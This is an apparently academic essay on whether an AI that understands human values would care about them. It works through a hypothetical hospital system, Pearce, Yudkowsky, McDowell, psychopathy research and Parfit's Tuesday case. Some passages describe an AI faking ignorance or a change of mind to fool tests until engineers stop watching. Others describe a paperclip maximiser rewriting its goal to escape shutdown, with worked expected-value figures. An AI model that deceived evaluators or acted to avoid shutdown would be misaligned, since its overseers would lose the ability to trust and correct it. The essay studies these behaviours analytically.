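One test is to have the system predict people's judgements in new cases, which must be chosen so that rival explanations lead to different predictions. For example, one patient wakes up in perfect health after an operation that nobody mentioned to her, and another is in pain after an operation she agreed to. The system is asked which of them will complain that the hospital wronged her. The ignorant system picks the patient in pain because it thinks patients want only to get well. The system that misreads its letters also picks her, because it thinks complaints come from illness. The indifferent and dissenting systems pick the healthy patient.

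One test is whether the system can state the opposing view in a way that the people who hold it accept. The system that reasons badly might write that patients demand to be asked because illness makes them suspicious, and no patient would accept that explanation. The dissenting system can state the case for consent better than the ethicists can. The indifferent system can probably do so too, since it knows what patients think. A system that predicts refusals from age and postcode without any idea why people refuse would also fail. The test can't show whether a system gives any weight to the view it has stated.

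We could test whether each system **changes its view when given relevant facts**, but the result depends on which facts we choose. The complaint letters change only the ignorant system's behaviour. To pick out the dissenting system, we need a fact that bears on its argument. Suppose a large trial shows that frightened patients choose as well as calm ones, and that no more patients die when hospitals ask for consent. The dissenting system had conceded that consent has some benefit but argued that the benefit wasn't worth the deaths. Without the deaths, its argument fails, and it should start asking. The indifferent system learns only that asking makes no difference to its death rate, which gives it no reason to start.

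**Giving the same answer when the wording changes.** We describe the neck operation twice, once in medical language and once as the story of a man who brings in one thing for repair and finds that the workers have cut away something else of his. The system with the domain-limited fault reasons well about other subjects, so it sees in the repair story that the man is angry because nobody asked him, but in the medical version it orders blood tests. The other three systems give the same answer both times, although the ignorant system's answer is wrong.

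| Test | Ignorance | Domain-limited irrationality | Indifference | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict complaints in new cases | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| State the case for consent | Fails | Fails | Probably passes | Passes |
| Read the complaint letters | Starts asking | No change | No change | No change |
| Learn that asking costs no lives | No change | No change | No change | Starts asking |
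| Judge the case in both wordings | Same answer | Different answers | Same answer | Same answer |

Four systems make six pairs to tell apart. Prediction separates ignorance and bad reasoning from indifference and disagreement, which covers four of the pairs. Stating the case for consent separates the same four. The letters separate ignorance from bad reasoning, and the trial separates indifference from disagreement, so in principle prediction and two well-chosen facts are enough. The change of wording is a second way to identify the system that reasons badly.

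In practice, the test with relevant facts is the hardest to interpret. Philosophers have the same trouble with moral disputes between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes disputes that come from missing facts, bias or poor reasoning from "radical" ones that would survive even in ideal conditions. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett may have found a radical one when they studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed this to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults, and traced that culture to herding societies, where a violent reputation kept thieves away from the cattle. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that no missing fact explains this moral difference. Others reply that the people involved may not have reflected on their views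 systematically enough. There is also no agreed list of what counts as a shortcoming, and philosophers disagree even about whether being influenced by emotion is one.

A hospital system could raise the same doubt. Suppose the dissenting system holds that protecting life always outweighs respecting a choice, however small the risk. The trial might not change its view, and in that test it would look the same as the indifferent system. It might instead have a subtle fault in its reasoning that neither of our two wordings reveals. Inconsistent answers are ambiguous too, because the system may have no settled view about consent, in which case none of the four descriptions fits.

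The tests also assume that the system isn't trying to influence the result. An indifferent system that expected its makers to replace its goal might pretend to be ignorant so that they would send it letters instead. Or it might pretend that the trial had persuaded it, and ask every patient politely until the engineers stopped watching. Knowledge is much harder to fake than ignorance, because a system that can't predict patients' reactions can't pretend that it can. Good predictions in truly new cases are therefore strong evidence that a system understands what people value, while bad predictions are weaker evidence that it doesn't. Whether a system with that understanding would also care about people is a separate dispute.

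### Reasons that people cannot follow

Suppose the system passes every test of understanding and still refuses to ask. When the ethicists want to know why, it gives them an argument that may be right, but none of them can follow it, even after years of study.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer puts people in the machine's place. He imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants and do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants, planning to spear them before they do any harm. Sometimes the humans are too late. The ants would consider this worse than having no humans at all, but nobody could explain to them what was happening, because they can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm.

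Another memoir describes a fungus that is killing the ants. The humans understand infectious disease, but they may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony and keep the others from following. They may not use an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

An ant would find the farm and the drug equally baffling. If the ants forbade everything they couldn't understand, they would be safe from the farms but die of the fungus, and if they permitted everything, they would get the farms along with the drug.

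Being unable to follow a system's reasons isn't evidence that it is irrational. It is evidence of wisdom only if wise systems are harder to follow than mistaken ones. Suppose some ethicists think there is a 30% chance that a system is right before they hear its argument, and then they can't follow the argument. If they would be unable to follow nine in ten sound arguments at its level, and nine in ten unsound ones, the chance stays at 30%. If they would spot the flaw in more of the unsound ones, so that they couldn't follow only six in ten, the chance rises to about 39%. But a system with bad reasons might make them obscure on purpose. If the ethicists couldn't follow any of its unsound arguments, and couldn't follow six in ten of its sound ones, the chance falls to about 20%. They would need to know which of these situations they were in, and they can't learn that from the argument they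 can't follow.

The system's record helps them somewhat, but it mostly covers outbreaks and operating lists, where anyone can count the results. They can also check parts of the argument. If it depends on the claim that asking leads to deaths, they can test that claim in a trial even when they can't assess the rest. And people can sometimes recognise a good argument that they couldn't have produced. The Pebblesorters stopped building heaps of 1,957 when they saw the heaps of 103 and 19, without knowing why this should persuade them. But a clever enough system might also persuade people with a worthless argument.

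Conitzer considers the more hopeful possibility that people could learn to understand anything important with enough time and help. He doubts that anyone can be confident of this, and points out that a century of work on quantum physics hasn't given us a good intuitive grasp of it.

The system might say that the patients would agree with it if they understood. In Conitzer's last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they knew what humans know. It decides that some of them would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The humans can't ask the ants, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the offer would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus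 their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them. The claim about the patients has the same weakness, and it gets weaker the more the patients differ from beings who could follow the argument.

Conitzer thinks people could more comfortably leave such decisions to a superintelligence if moral realism is true, because there would then be a right answer for it to find. But he asks what we would do if the right answer were to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone could understand that answer, believe it and still try to stop the system from acting on it.

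## Can a mind understand human values without being moved by them?

The indifferent hospital system predicts which patients would refuse an operation, and then operates on them anyway. Several philosophers would say that nobody could build such a system. They argue that if it really understood why the man with the broken wrist was angry, it would care at least a little, so a system that doesn't care doesn't fully understand his anger.

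The answer depends on what "understand" means. A system might predict what people will say and do, such as which patients will complain. It might apply people's value concepts to new cases, for example by calling it humiliating, as patients would, when a nurse discusses a patient's weight in a crowded lift. Or it might appreciate why the humiliation matters, and see it as a reason not to treat people that way. Engineers can test the first two abilities by comparing the system's answers with patients' answers, but it is much less clear how they would test the third.

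### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, thinks that nobody can fully appreciate suffering without caring about it. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that minds can represent pain more or less fully, and that a mind has to feel pain to fully represent what it is like. Part of what agony is like is wanting it to stop, so a mind that fully represented someone else's agony would want that agony to stop too. Pearce grants that benevolence and intelligence look unrelated at first, since some sociopaths do well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer. But he thinks these sociopaths represent only the formal properties of pain, such as what causes it and how people react to it, and not what it is like.

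Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own bodies. People who felt every injury they caused would not hurt others for fun. He imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence that has a much more powerful version of this ability and grasps every possible first-person perspective as well as the facts of physics.

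In postings collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce argues that someone who seems to understand another person's terror but enjoys it has misrepresented it, because there is nothing enjoyable about it for the victim. He compares this to stimulating the part of the brain that makes everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning. The person laughing has a less accurate view of the drowning than before, because it hasn't become funny.

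This answer assumes that a reaction to someone's feeling must resemble the feeling. But a runner who won a race last year and loses it this year by a tenth of a second may know exactly how happy the new winner is, and feel worse for knowing it. Her misery doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the winner's happiness.

Even a mind that felt everyone's pain would need to decide how much weight to give it. Pearce thinks that giving one's own preferences extra weight is a bias. In his view, each of us seems to be at the centre of the world because we have direct access only to our own experiences, and evolution favoured animals that acted on this illusion. He compares ignoring a stranger's stronger preference to young Jill raiding her own pension. She can't feel her older self's wish to avoid poverty, but we would call her irrational if she ignored it. Unlike the stranger, though, the pensioner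 is someone Jill will become.

Even if Pearce is right, people might not like the result. He thinks a full-spectrum superintelligence couldn't hurt anyone wantonly, but that it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". A hospital run by such a system would never leave patients in pain, but it might operate on them without asking if they would wake up happy. Patients may want to be asked even when not asking would cause no suffering.

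Pearce also exempts ordinary computers from his argument. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he calls them "zombies" because he thinks they have no experiences. He suspects that a brain combines its many processes into one experience through quantum coherence, which he admits is speculative. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that coherence on that scale would last no more than 10⁻¹³ seconds in a brain.

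Pearce doubted that a machine without experiences could predict people well, since it would have to calculate what the particles in their brains would do, which would take longer than the age of the universe. An easier method is to learn from the enormous record of what people have said and done. Pearce accepted that regularities in behaviour allow some fallible predictions, and language models have since made much progress with this method. His argument therefore applies to appreciation, and does not rule out a digital system that predicts people well but does not care about them.

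G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the extract, objected that Pearce expects a superintelligence to model other minds the way people do. People seem to model others with the same mechanisms they use to model themselves, which may be why someone else's pain can hurt. A machine that used separate mechanisms to model itself and others would not have this reason to feel anything in response to another's pain.

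### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a guide to the theory of rational choice co-written by crazy88. One of its examples of a rational agent was Jane, who chooses a hamburger. Pearce objected that Jane was irrational, because a cow's preference not to have its throat slit is much stronger than her preference for a burger. He later asked how a paperclip maximiser could carry on as before once it discovered what agony is like.

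Yudkowsky, who had once held a similar view, replied that Pearce was mistaking a fact about how his own brain motivates him for a fact about happiness. The brain marks some states as things to pursue, but we can't observe how it does this, so the pull seems to belong to happiness itself. We also use our own brains to imagine another mind that fully understands happiness, so we imagine that it feels the pull too.

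A paperclip maximiser doesn't need any of this. It can model people in any amount of detail, including how a brain produces happiness, how much a person wants to be happy, and why people write essays about how hard happiness is to describe. As with the smile counter, these predictions don't change its goal unless somebody has designed it that way.

Pearce could insist that the machine still doesn't know what happiness is like. Yudkowsky answered that this makes being moved part of the definition of knowledge, and that people would fail by the same definition. If a paperclip maximiser had feelings about paperclips, then by that definition no human could know what they were like without wanting to make paperclips above all else. He preferred to define knowing more as ruling out more ways the world could be, and so predicting it better. A machine that keeps getting better at acting on the world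 can be expected to gain this kind of knowledge, but not necessarily the kind that requires being moved.

Pearce wasn't persuaded. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents could know everything about each other's experiences and still disagree, and he compared such a disagreement to a fist fight between two mirror-touch synaesthetes. Someone else in the thread replied that sharing perceptions isn't the same as sharing motives.

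Another participant divided the dispute into two questions: whether an experience such as agony can be separated from its effect on what one wants, and whether a mind can model an experience accurately without having it. Pearce's argument requires the answer to both to be no. If agony can occur without the wish for it to stop, a machine could feel our agony and remain unmoved. If a machine can model agony accurately without feeling it, the machine could remain unmoved even if agony always motivates those who feel it.

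The human evidence on the first question is mixed. Pearce himself mentioned in the thread that heroin is said to produce bliss without desire. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that a pinprick hurts but don't seem to mind it. But people who can't feel pain because of severe leprosy tend to ignore substitute warnings, such as bells or flashing lights, until the warnings are strong enough to make them suffer. Pearce could say that people with asymbolia feel pain without suffering, and that suffering always motivates. This may be true, but it comes close to defining suffering as whatever motivates.

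The question about modelling matters more for machines. One commenter argued that a sufficiently detailed model of a person in pain would itself be in pain, so part of the paperclip maximiser would suffer. The reply was that this part would have no control over what the machine did, just as a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it still hits whoever is in the way. The simulated person's pain would be terrible, but it wouldn't make the machine treat people any better.

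Yudkowsky's argument works for prediction, but it doesn't show that a perfect predictor would know everything about happiness. Philosophers of mind still dispute whether it would. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, defends the related claim that a superintelligence could reliably benefit us only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that can be thwarted and relationships that can go badly. Experience helps people understand one another. But an obstetrician who has never given birth can learn from thousands of patients when women in labour are likely to want pain relief, and may judge this better than a mother who remembers only her own labour.

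### Who can learn the word "cruel"?

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell attacked the idea that we can always split a concept such as cruelty into a neutral description of certain acts and an attitude towards them. If we could, an outsider could learn the description by itself and use it to predict which new acts people would call cruel, without trying to make sense of their disapproval. McDowell saw no reason to expect this. Mocking a man's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and telling a dying woman that her son isn't coming can all be cruel, but they have little else in common, and telling the woman might be kind. Someone who saw no point in the concern behind the word would have only a list of past examples to go on when judging a new act.

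McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of a pupil who learns to add two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both our rule and his, just as Yudkowsky's fifteen training pictures fitted two rules about smiles. We continue the series as other people do because we share their sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell thought we apply moral words as others do for the same reason.

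Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that if cruel acts shared no pattern, nobody could learn the word "cruel". Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe any act without evaluating it, such as whether anyone was hurt and whether the victim had agreed. These facts can combine to give 1,048,576 kinds of act. If a child heard adults judge 200 of these and no pattern connected the cruel ones, she would have to guess about the rest. But people learn such words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases, so there must be a pattern.

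McDowell's defenders can answer that only someone who reacts as the child does can see the pattern. She winces at the same things as her parents and lets this guide her, which may well be how children learn the word. But her wincing depends on what she sees and hears, so some regularity must still connect the neutral facts with the word. That regularity might be too complicated for anyone to write down, and a machine that never winces might need far more examples than a child to learn it. Its best method might be to model people's concerns and predict how someone with those concerns would react to each new act.

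McDowell could accept much of this. His 1981 argument is about an outsider who doesn't try to make sense of people's concerns, and it doesn't require her to share them. An anthropologist can learn to use a community's word for sacrilege by finding out what its members hold sacred, even if nothing is sacred to her. The argument therefore implies only that a machine must understand the concern behind a value concept to use it.

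In papers from 1978 and 1979, McDowell made a stronger claim, which applies to appreciation. He held that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation is enough to move her, and that anyone who remains unmoved doesn't see it quite the same way. A kind guest at a party sees a shy man standing alone as someone she should go and talk to. Another guest sees that he is shy and alone, knows how he feels, and stays where she is. McDowell would say that the second guest has missed something, but it is hard to say what. If the only difference between the guests is that the second isn't moved, then saying she has missed something only restates that she is indifferent.

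### Moral judgement and motivation

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging something right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Smith defended a version of it in 1994 with the example of a voter who is persuaded that it would be right to support a different party. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for that party. Smith argued that this happens too reliably for the motivation to come from anything other than the judgment itself. Externalists, who deny the necessary connection, can say that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this misdescribed good people, who care directly about their friends and justice, not only about doing the right thing.

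Externalists point to the amoralist, who agrees that something is wrong and asks why he should care. David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can easily imagine such a person. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist isn't making a real moral judgement, and that by "wrong" he means only what other people call wrong.

Smith compared him to a woman blind from birth who is connected to a machine that lets her feel the colours of objects through her skin. She uses "red" and "green" correctly, but this doesn't settle whether she has the same colour concepts as people who can see, since both sides expect her to give correct answers. The hospital system raises the same question if its answers about which operations are wrong are always correct but it carries out those operations anyway.

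Internalism applies only to a system that makes moral judgements of its own. An indifferent superintelligence might never need to do more than predict that patients will call an operation wrong. Internalists may be right that such a system doesn't "really" judge the operation wrong, but that wouldn't make the patients any safer.

Even a system that made moral judgements might not act on them. Internalism implies some motivation, but it could be very weak. The system might be slightly motivated to ask for consent and still let the death rate outweigh that every time. In Smith's version of internalism, people who judge an act right are motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational. A system could therefore sincerely judge that it should ask and have no motivation to do so, although Smith would call it irrational.

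### What psychopathic offenders know

Psychopathic people might be real examples of the amoralist. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. If psychopathic people understand morality as well as anyone else, understanding it doesn't guarantee caring about it. If they don't, people may need certain feelings to understand morality.

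Early evidence suggested that psychopaths don't understand human values. One test asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. As Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that pulling hair isn't. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this kind of test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten others. The psychopathic group failed to draw the distinction, but surprisingly, they tended to say that even breaches of convention stayed wrong with permission. A common explanation is that people who don't empathise with victims can't see why hurting someone is different from breaking a rule.

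An offender who hopes to be released has a good reason to tell a psychologist that breaking any rule is always wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made this strategy useless by telling 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking them to pick out which. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders did, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

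*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They used different tests, mainly dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several and questionnaires about people's reasons for moral decisions. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. If the true correlation on the test of moral and conventional wrongs were also 0.14, a study of 109 people would detect it only about three times in ten, so the 2012 result doesn't rule out a small deficit.

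Even the figure of 0.14 may be too high. The average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the atypical answer in the dilemmas, though many utilitarians would call it correct. In a 2010 study they discuss, Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care.

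Other studies have found larger differences, though some of these concern what people care about rather than what they know. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five kinds of moral concern. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, which is what we would expect if they understood these concerns but didn't share them. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and so miss problems with judging distress. It found that psychopathy did affect people's judgements when they were asked separately about causing fear and causing physical harm.

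A better way to separate knowledge from concern is to ask about each directly. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which some American participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, while others said whether society would. If people with more psychopathic traits simply misunderstood what society thinks, psychopathy should relate to both sets of answers in the same way. If they understood it but had different standards, the relation should be much weaker for the answers about society. The results suggested that both explanations were partly true.

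### Patients with frontal damage

Someone with lifelong psychopathy may never have learned moral concepts in the normal way, so internalists can question whether he means the same thing by "wrong" as other people do. In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies instead considered people who had grown up normally and later suffered damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps connect emotion with decisions. The best known, called EVR, was an accountant who had a brain tumour removed when he was 35. Afterwards he was still highly intelligent, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. When Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him in 1991, he could still work out what people should do in difficult social situations, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level that most adults never reach.

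In 1990 Damasio and colleagues showed emotionally charged pictures, including scenes of disaster and injury, to five patients with similar damage. Such pictures make most people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. The patients' skin showed almost no change, although it responded normally to a loud noise. One of them said he knew the pictures should disturb him but that they didn't.

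Roskies argued that these patients still make sincere moral judgements and have lost only the motivation that used to come with them. They understood the word "wrong" before the damage and still use it correctly. If she is right, moral judgements move most people because of how their brains are wired, and a mind with different wiring could make the same judgements without being moved.

Her critics doubted both halves of this claim. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued in 2008 that a weak skin response is poor evidence of missing motivation, and that the patients were tested only on hypothetical cases. A man who can say what someone in debt ought to do may still never think, when it matters, that he himself ought to repay his friend. He would then not have made the judgement, so he wouldn't be an example of someone who makes it and feels nothing. Michael Cholbi had objected in 2006 that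 we normally infer people's beliefs partly from what they do, so we shouldn't simply take the patients' word for theirs.

The patients' judgement may not be fully intact either. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six of them were unusually willing to approve of acts such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing a whole group. They answered easier moral questions much as other people did.

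Age at the time of the damage also seems to matter. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Unlike EVR, they reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children. People may therefore need certain emotional responses to learn about morality, but may keep much of what they have learned if they lose those responses later. However, there were only two patients, and the early damage may have affected other abilities they needed for learning about morality.

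### From patients to machines

One clear case could refute the claim that moral judgement moves every possible mind. If EVR sincerely judged that he should repay a friend and had no motivation to do it, the strongest form of internalism would be false for machines as well as for people. But even if moral judgements moved every human who ever lived, they might not move a machine, because human brains all share much the same design and a machine's could be very different.

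Evidence that some people can't learn moral concepts has the same limitation. A child learns from a few years of examples, and her own reactions help her make sense of them. A machine could learn from millions of complaints, apologies and arguments by people who had those reactions. The patients injured as infants show that one way of learning can fail, but not that it is the only way.

The evidence on psychopathy also doesn't show that a machine without feelings would learn these concepts. People with psychopathic traits still have experiences they can draw on. A man who cheats a pensioner out of her savings has probably been disappointed himself, and can use this to predict how she will feel. If he knows right from wrong and doesn't care, his case shows that a mind can understand values without caring about them, but not that it can understand them without ever having felt anything.

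Suppose a hospital system with no feelings learns to predict its patients' reactions and to use their moral words correctly, but still doesn't ask for consent. Pearce would say it doesn't fully understand the patients, while Yudkowsky would say it understands them but isn't moved. To fix the system, Pearce would want it to feel what the patients feel. Yudkowsky would expect those feelings to make no difference unless somebody also connected them to how the system chooses what to do.

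## Is a strange final goal a mistake that reflection would correct?

The indifferent hospital system pursues the lowest possible death rate and gives no weight to consent. Suppose its engineers stop all operations for a year and leave the system to consider whether this is a good goal. If the goal is a mistake, a system that reasons better than people should be able to find and correct it. If it is not a mistake, the system could reflect for any length of time and still operate on patients without their consent.

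David Hume would have expected a superintelligence to keep a strange final goal. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, such as the belief that a certain fruit will taste good, or if it led someone to choose means that wouldn't work. A person who prefers the end of the world, knows what that involves and chooses means that work has made neither error.

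### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit looked for a preference so strange that even Hume's sympathisers would call it irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he would rather book a very painful operation for next Tuesday than a much milder one for next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who feels it. Bostrom quotes this passage, in which Parfit adds, "This indifference is a bare fact."

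Parfit imagined a man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He argued that this preference is irrational because pain is just as bad on a Tuesday, so the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. If Parfit was right, a final preference can be a mistake even when it involves no false belief or badly chosen means, and the paperclip maximiser's goal might be a mistake too.

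One could extend his argument by saying that good goals, like good theories, don't contain arbitrary exceptions. A physicist who proposed a law of gravity that didn't hold on Tuesdays would need very strong evidence. But a preference for simplicity does little to rule out the paperclip maximiser's goal, which is much simpler than anything people value. The man with the missing growth cares about his health, his family, being asked, and not looking foolish in front of the nurses, and he would weigh these differently from one day to the next. A system that removed everything arbitrary from its goals might end up with goals more like the paperclip maximiser's than like his.

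Most people also care about when pain happens. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether she had a long, painful operation yesterday or is due to have a short one tomorrow. In her place, most of us would hope we'd had the long operation, though it means more pain in total. Some philosophers call this preference irrational, but many don't. Evolution may explain why we have this preference and not the one about Tuesdays, but that wouldn't justify it.

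Sharon Street defended Parfit's man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). In her view, what people have reason to do depends on what they already value. An "ideally coherent eccentric", her term for someone whose values are very odd but fit together perfectly, is therefore making no mistake. To show this, she described people with the Tuesday preference in much more detail than Parfit had.

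*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) discusses an imagined man whose peculiar evolutionary history makes his psychology change every Tuesday. On that day he still feels pain but is calm about it, so he schedules his operations for Tuesdays. Petersen agrees that this man is coherent, but suggests that he is really avoiding the distress that pain usually causes, and that he avoids it every day. If so, his final preference is quite ordinary, and the example doesn't show that a strange final preference can be rational.

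### Hortense and the thugs

Street's other character, Hortense, whom she describes as "a person at war with herself", is closer to Parfit's original. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel unless she stops herself. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan and try to escape.

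Bostrom replied to Parfit that someone with this preference may be irrational without being unintelligent. Parfit's man may lack some sensitivity to "objective reason" and still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Petersen objects that Hortense is not excellent at planning, since her goals seem to change twice a week. Bostrom himself expects intelligent agents to keep their final goals stable, because an agent that changes its goal is less likely to achieve the one it has now.

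The damage can be expensive. Suppose Hortense has an appointment for a pinprick on Wednesday. On Monday a clinic offers, for £1, to replace it with an hour of agony on Tuesday. She accepts, because on Monday she doesn't care about pain she will feel on Tuesday. Just after midnight the clinic offers to switch the appointments back for £500, and she accepts again. She has paid £501 to return to her original appointment, and the clinic can make the same offers next week.

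However, only a careless Hortense would fall for this. A good planner would foresee on Monday that she was going to pay £500 on Tuesday, and would either turn down the first offer or make sure she couldn't accept the second. Her preferences make planning harder for her than for most people, but she may be very good at it.

Software might solve this problem better by rewriting its own preferences. If Hortense could do this, her best move on Monday would be to make herself stop objecting to pain when Tuesday comes. She could then dismiss the thugs, and the clinic would have nothing to sell her. She would be coherent but even stranger than before, because she would be indifferent to pain on Tuesdays while she felt it. She wouldn't remove the indifference on a Tuesday either, because she still wouldn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

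Petersen's objection therefore shows that Parfit's man is a poor example of flawless planning, at least if he resembles Hortense. But it doesn't show that reflection would give him normal preferences. Richard Chappell complained in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that reversals at midnight complicate the case. The hospital system has no such reversals, because its goal is a low death rate every day of the week.

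### Judging a new goal by the old one

Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to protect its final goals "goal-content integrity". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains this tendency using the example of a paperclip maximiser that has been prompted to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, the machine needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. It keeps its goal because it predicts that doing so will produce, say, 10²⁰ paperclips, while switching to preserving ecosystems will produce only a few boxes.

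A more intelligent machine would predict both numbers more accurately and reach the same decision. It might also understand the case for ecosystems better than any ecologist. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal, which a superintelligence would probably have, from a motive to change it, which it might lack.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". This answer makes the theory very hard to refute, since any machine that improved its goal by reflection would count as having had a different goal from the start. Häggström admits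 that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what his opponents deny.

People, at least, seem to change their final goals. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and company over money, and we think he is better for it. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This doesn't fit Scrooge very well. Häggström's explanation is that people often don't know their final goals, so they try different ones until one suits them. A machine that knew its goal exactly wouldn't need to experiment.

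Scrooge also didn't choose his new values by his old standard, which was whether something would make him richer. Three ghosts frightened and saddened him, and he woke up caring about different things. Something similar could happen to a machine if its makers retrained it or a fault altered its goal. The argument for goal preservation covers only changes that the machine itself chooses, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine can prevent the others.

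Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different doubt in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that dropping a goal is never instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take effective means to the goals it has. A machine can do this for as long as it has the paperclip goal. Once it drops the goal, it has no reason to make paperclips, so it isn't failing to do anything that rationality requires.

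Even if they are right, a machine built to choose whichever action will lead to the most paperclips has no reason to drop its goal. Dropping the goal is one of the actions it compares, and would lead to far fewer paperclips than keeping it. Whether rationality permits dropping a goal matters more for a machine that chooses in a looser way, or that looks only one step ahead and doesn't count the paperclips its later self would fail to make.

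### When changing the goal pays

Even a machine that judges everything by its present goal might have reason to change that goal, and Bostrom lists four such cases. It might change its goal so that others will trust it, or because others have preferences about what its goal should be. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its goal might take up so much memory, and matter so rarely, that deleting that part is worthwhile.

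In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because obeying leads to more paperclips. Suppose it would make 10²⁰ paperclips if it escaped, and none if it tried and failed. If it trusts the offer, it should still obey unless its chance of escaping is above one in a thousand. Häggström notes that refusing might be rational under functional decision theory, a recent and controversial theory of rational choice that is partly meant to protect agents from blackmail.

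*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines when it makes sense for an agent to change its final goal. In most cases, the agent must expect the change to serve its present goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. In the paper's opening story, a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would guess that it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

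Suppose the machine has a 5% chance of surviving with its old goal and would then make 10²⁰ paperclips. With the mixed goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving and would then make 4 × 10¹⁹. Changing its goal raises the expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10¹⁹, about seven times as many. In the story, the machine later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it no longer wants to.

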